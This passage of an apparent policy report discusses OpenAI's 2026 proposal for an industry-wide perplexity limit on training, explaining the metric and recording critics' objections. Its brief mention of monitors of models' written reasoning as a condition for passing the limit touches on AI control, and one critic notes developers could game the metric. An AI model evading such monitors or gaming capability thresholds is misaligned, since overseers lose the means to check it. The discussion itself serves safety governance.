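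Politicians were still paying attention to warnings in November, but the ones they responded to came from anonymous staff. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, who said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until the next year. Anthropic's little-publicised determination two weeks earlier had attracted much less attention.

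Most declarations can serve their purpose even if the public ignores them. OpenAI must add safeguards when it rates a model High, whether or not anyone reads the system card. Warning fatigue is a greater danger when a warning is meant to get outsiders to act, especially if it uses the same words as dozens of routine ones.

### OpenAI's proposal for a common limit

Two days before Mills' article, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a limit that would apply to every developer. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that companies should compare their models using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

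A language model reads part of a text and gives each possible next token a probability. Testers take the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, reverse the sign, and average the results over a long text. This average is the log-perplexity, and a lower number means better predictions. If a model gave every correct token a 50% chance, its log-perplexity would be 0.69 and its perplexity would be 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

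OpenAI measured its own models on unpublished text from its internal code and published the figures. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's recent models below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics. Assuming OpenAI uses the usual natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, GPT-4 gave it 40%, and the mathematics model gave it 47%. Small improvements in prediction can therefore accompany large changes in what a model can do.

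Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.7 but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they can better understand and monitor their models. A successor to today's monitors of written reasoning is one example of how they could do this. OpenAI separately proposed that monitorability should be the test for passing the first limit.

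A limit on models' general ability would avoid two weaknesses of the current declarations. Each developer now writes its own thresholds, and most thresholds concern a danger that somebody has already thought of. A general limit would apply before anyone knew what a more capable model might do, but it would not indicate which danger to prepare for.

Perplexity has a serious gap as a measure because it describes the model after pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Much of the recent progress came from later training in reasoning and tool use. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, on thezvi, Mowshowitz points out that the scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In that period, OpenAI's models went from having no High rating in biology to receiving one routinely. A limit based on perplexity alone would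 have missed most of that change. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning improves a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity, and he proposes using other measurements as well.

A better perplexity score also doesn't always mean a more accurate model, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves mathematically. For example, a model that answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly but always gives its answers a probability of 99.9% has a log-perplexity of about 0.69. A model that answers only 80% correctly but gives its answers a probability of 80% has a better (lower) score of about 0.50, because log-perplexity heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

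Comparisons between companies are harder still, because each divides text into tokens differently. Suppose one company's model divides a passage into 100 tokens and scores 0.80 on each, where lower is better, for a total of 80. Another divides the same passage into 140 tokens and scores 0.60 on each, for a total of 84. The second model predicts the passage slightly worse, but its score per token looks much better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple limit per token would make Anthropic's models appear closer to the limit. OpenAI staff replied that they were not making a specific proposal and that adjusting for this difference would be easy.

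Stein-Perlman, the analyst who had questioned OpenAI's rating of o3, objected to the whole approach in a comment on that post. He argued that a developer could easily make its model's perplexity worse while barely harming the abilities the developer cares about. He also warned that companies would keep finding better methods while they waited below the limit, and could advance very quickly once the limit ended. He would rather cap computing power or require a delay before companies use new models. Davidmanheim thought perplexity was harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but agreed that a limit on pretraining alone would not be enough.

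Other specialists welcomed the disclosure itself. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural thing to track and hoped other companies would publish theirs. Microsoft then reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. This figure is directly comparable with OpenAI's because Microsoft used the same test text and split it into tokens the same way.

Each company that publishes makes silence harder for the others to explain, as Grossman and Milgrom's argument would predict. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to release its scores too, but recognised that it might have an innocent reason to wait. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public and was in a legally sensitive "quiet period" until 14 December, and investors might ask why a new figure had not been in the prospectus.

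The proposal also partly supports the suspicion that AI companies warn about danger to get rules that favour them. OpenAI writes that shared standards are essential to keep cautious companies from falling behind, and complains that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". It wants its rivals to accept the same restraint, and the simplest version of its measure would have counted against its closest rival. Mowshowitz similarly reads Anthropic's prospectus as ruling out most of the company's plan to slow down unless the rest of the industry joins in.

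But a sincerely worried company would also ask for common rules, because if it slowed down alone, it would fall behind while the danger from its competitors remained. The request therefore doesn't show which motive a company has. The rules and government actions so far also don't fit well with lobbying for commercial advantage. California's strictest duties fall on the largest developers, and Anthropic lost the use of two models for 18 days under the export controls.

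A limit on general ability would restrict the most advanced developer first and give slower competitors time to catch up, so a leader trying to protect its position would not normally want one. The limit's effect on OpenAI would depend on where it was set. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date for it to start, so OpenAI has not yet committed to stopping at any particular point.
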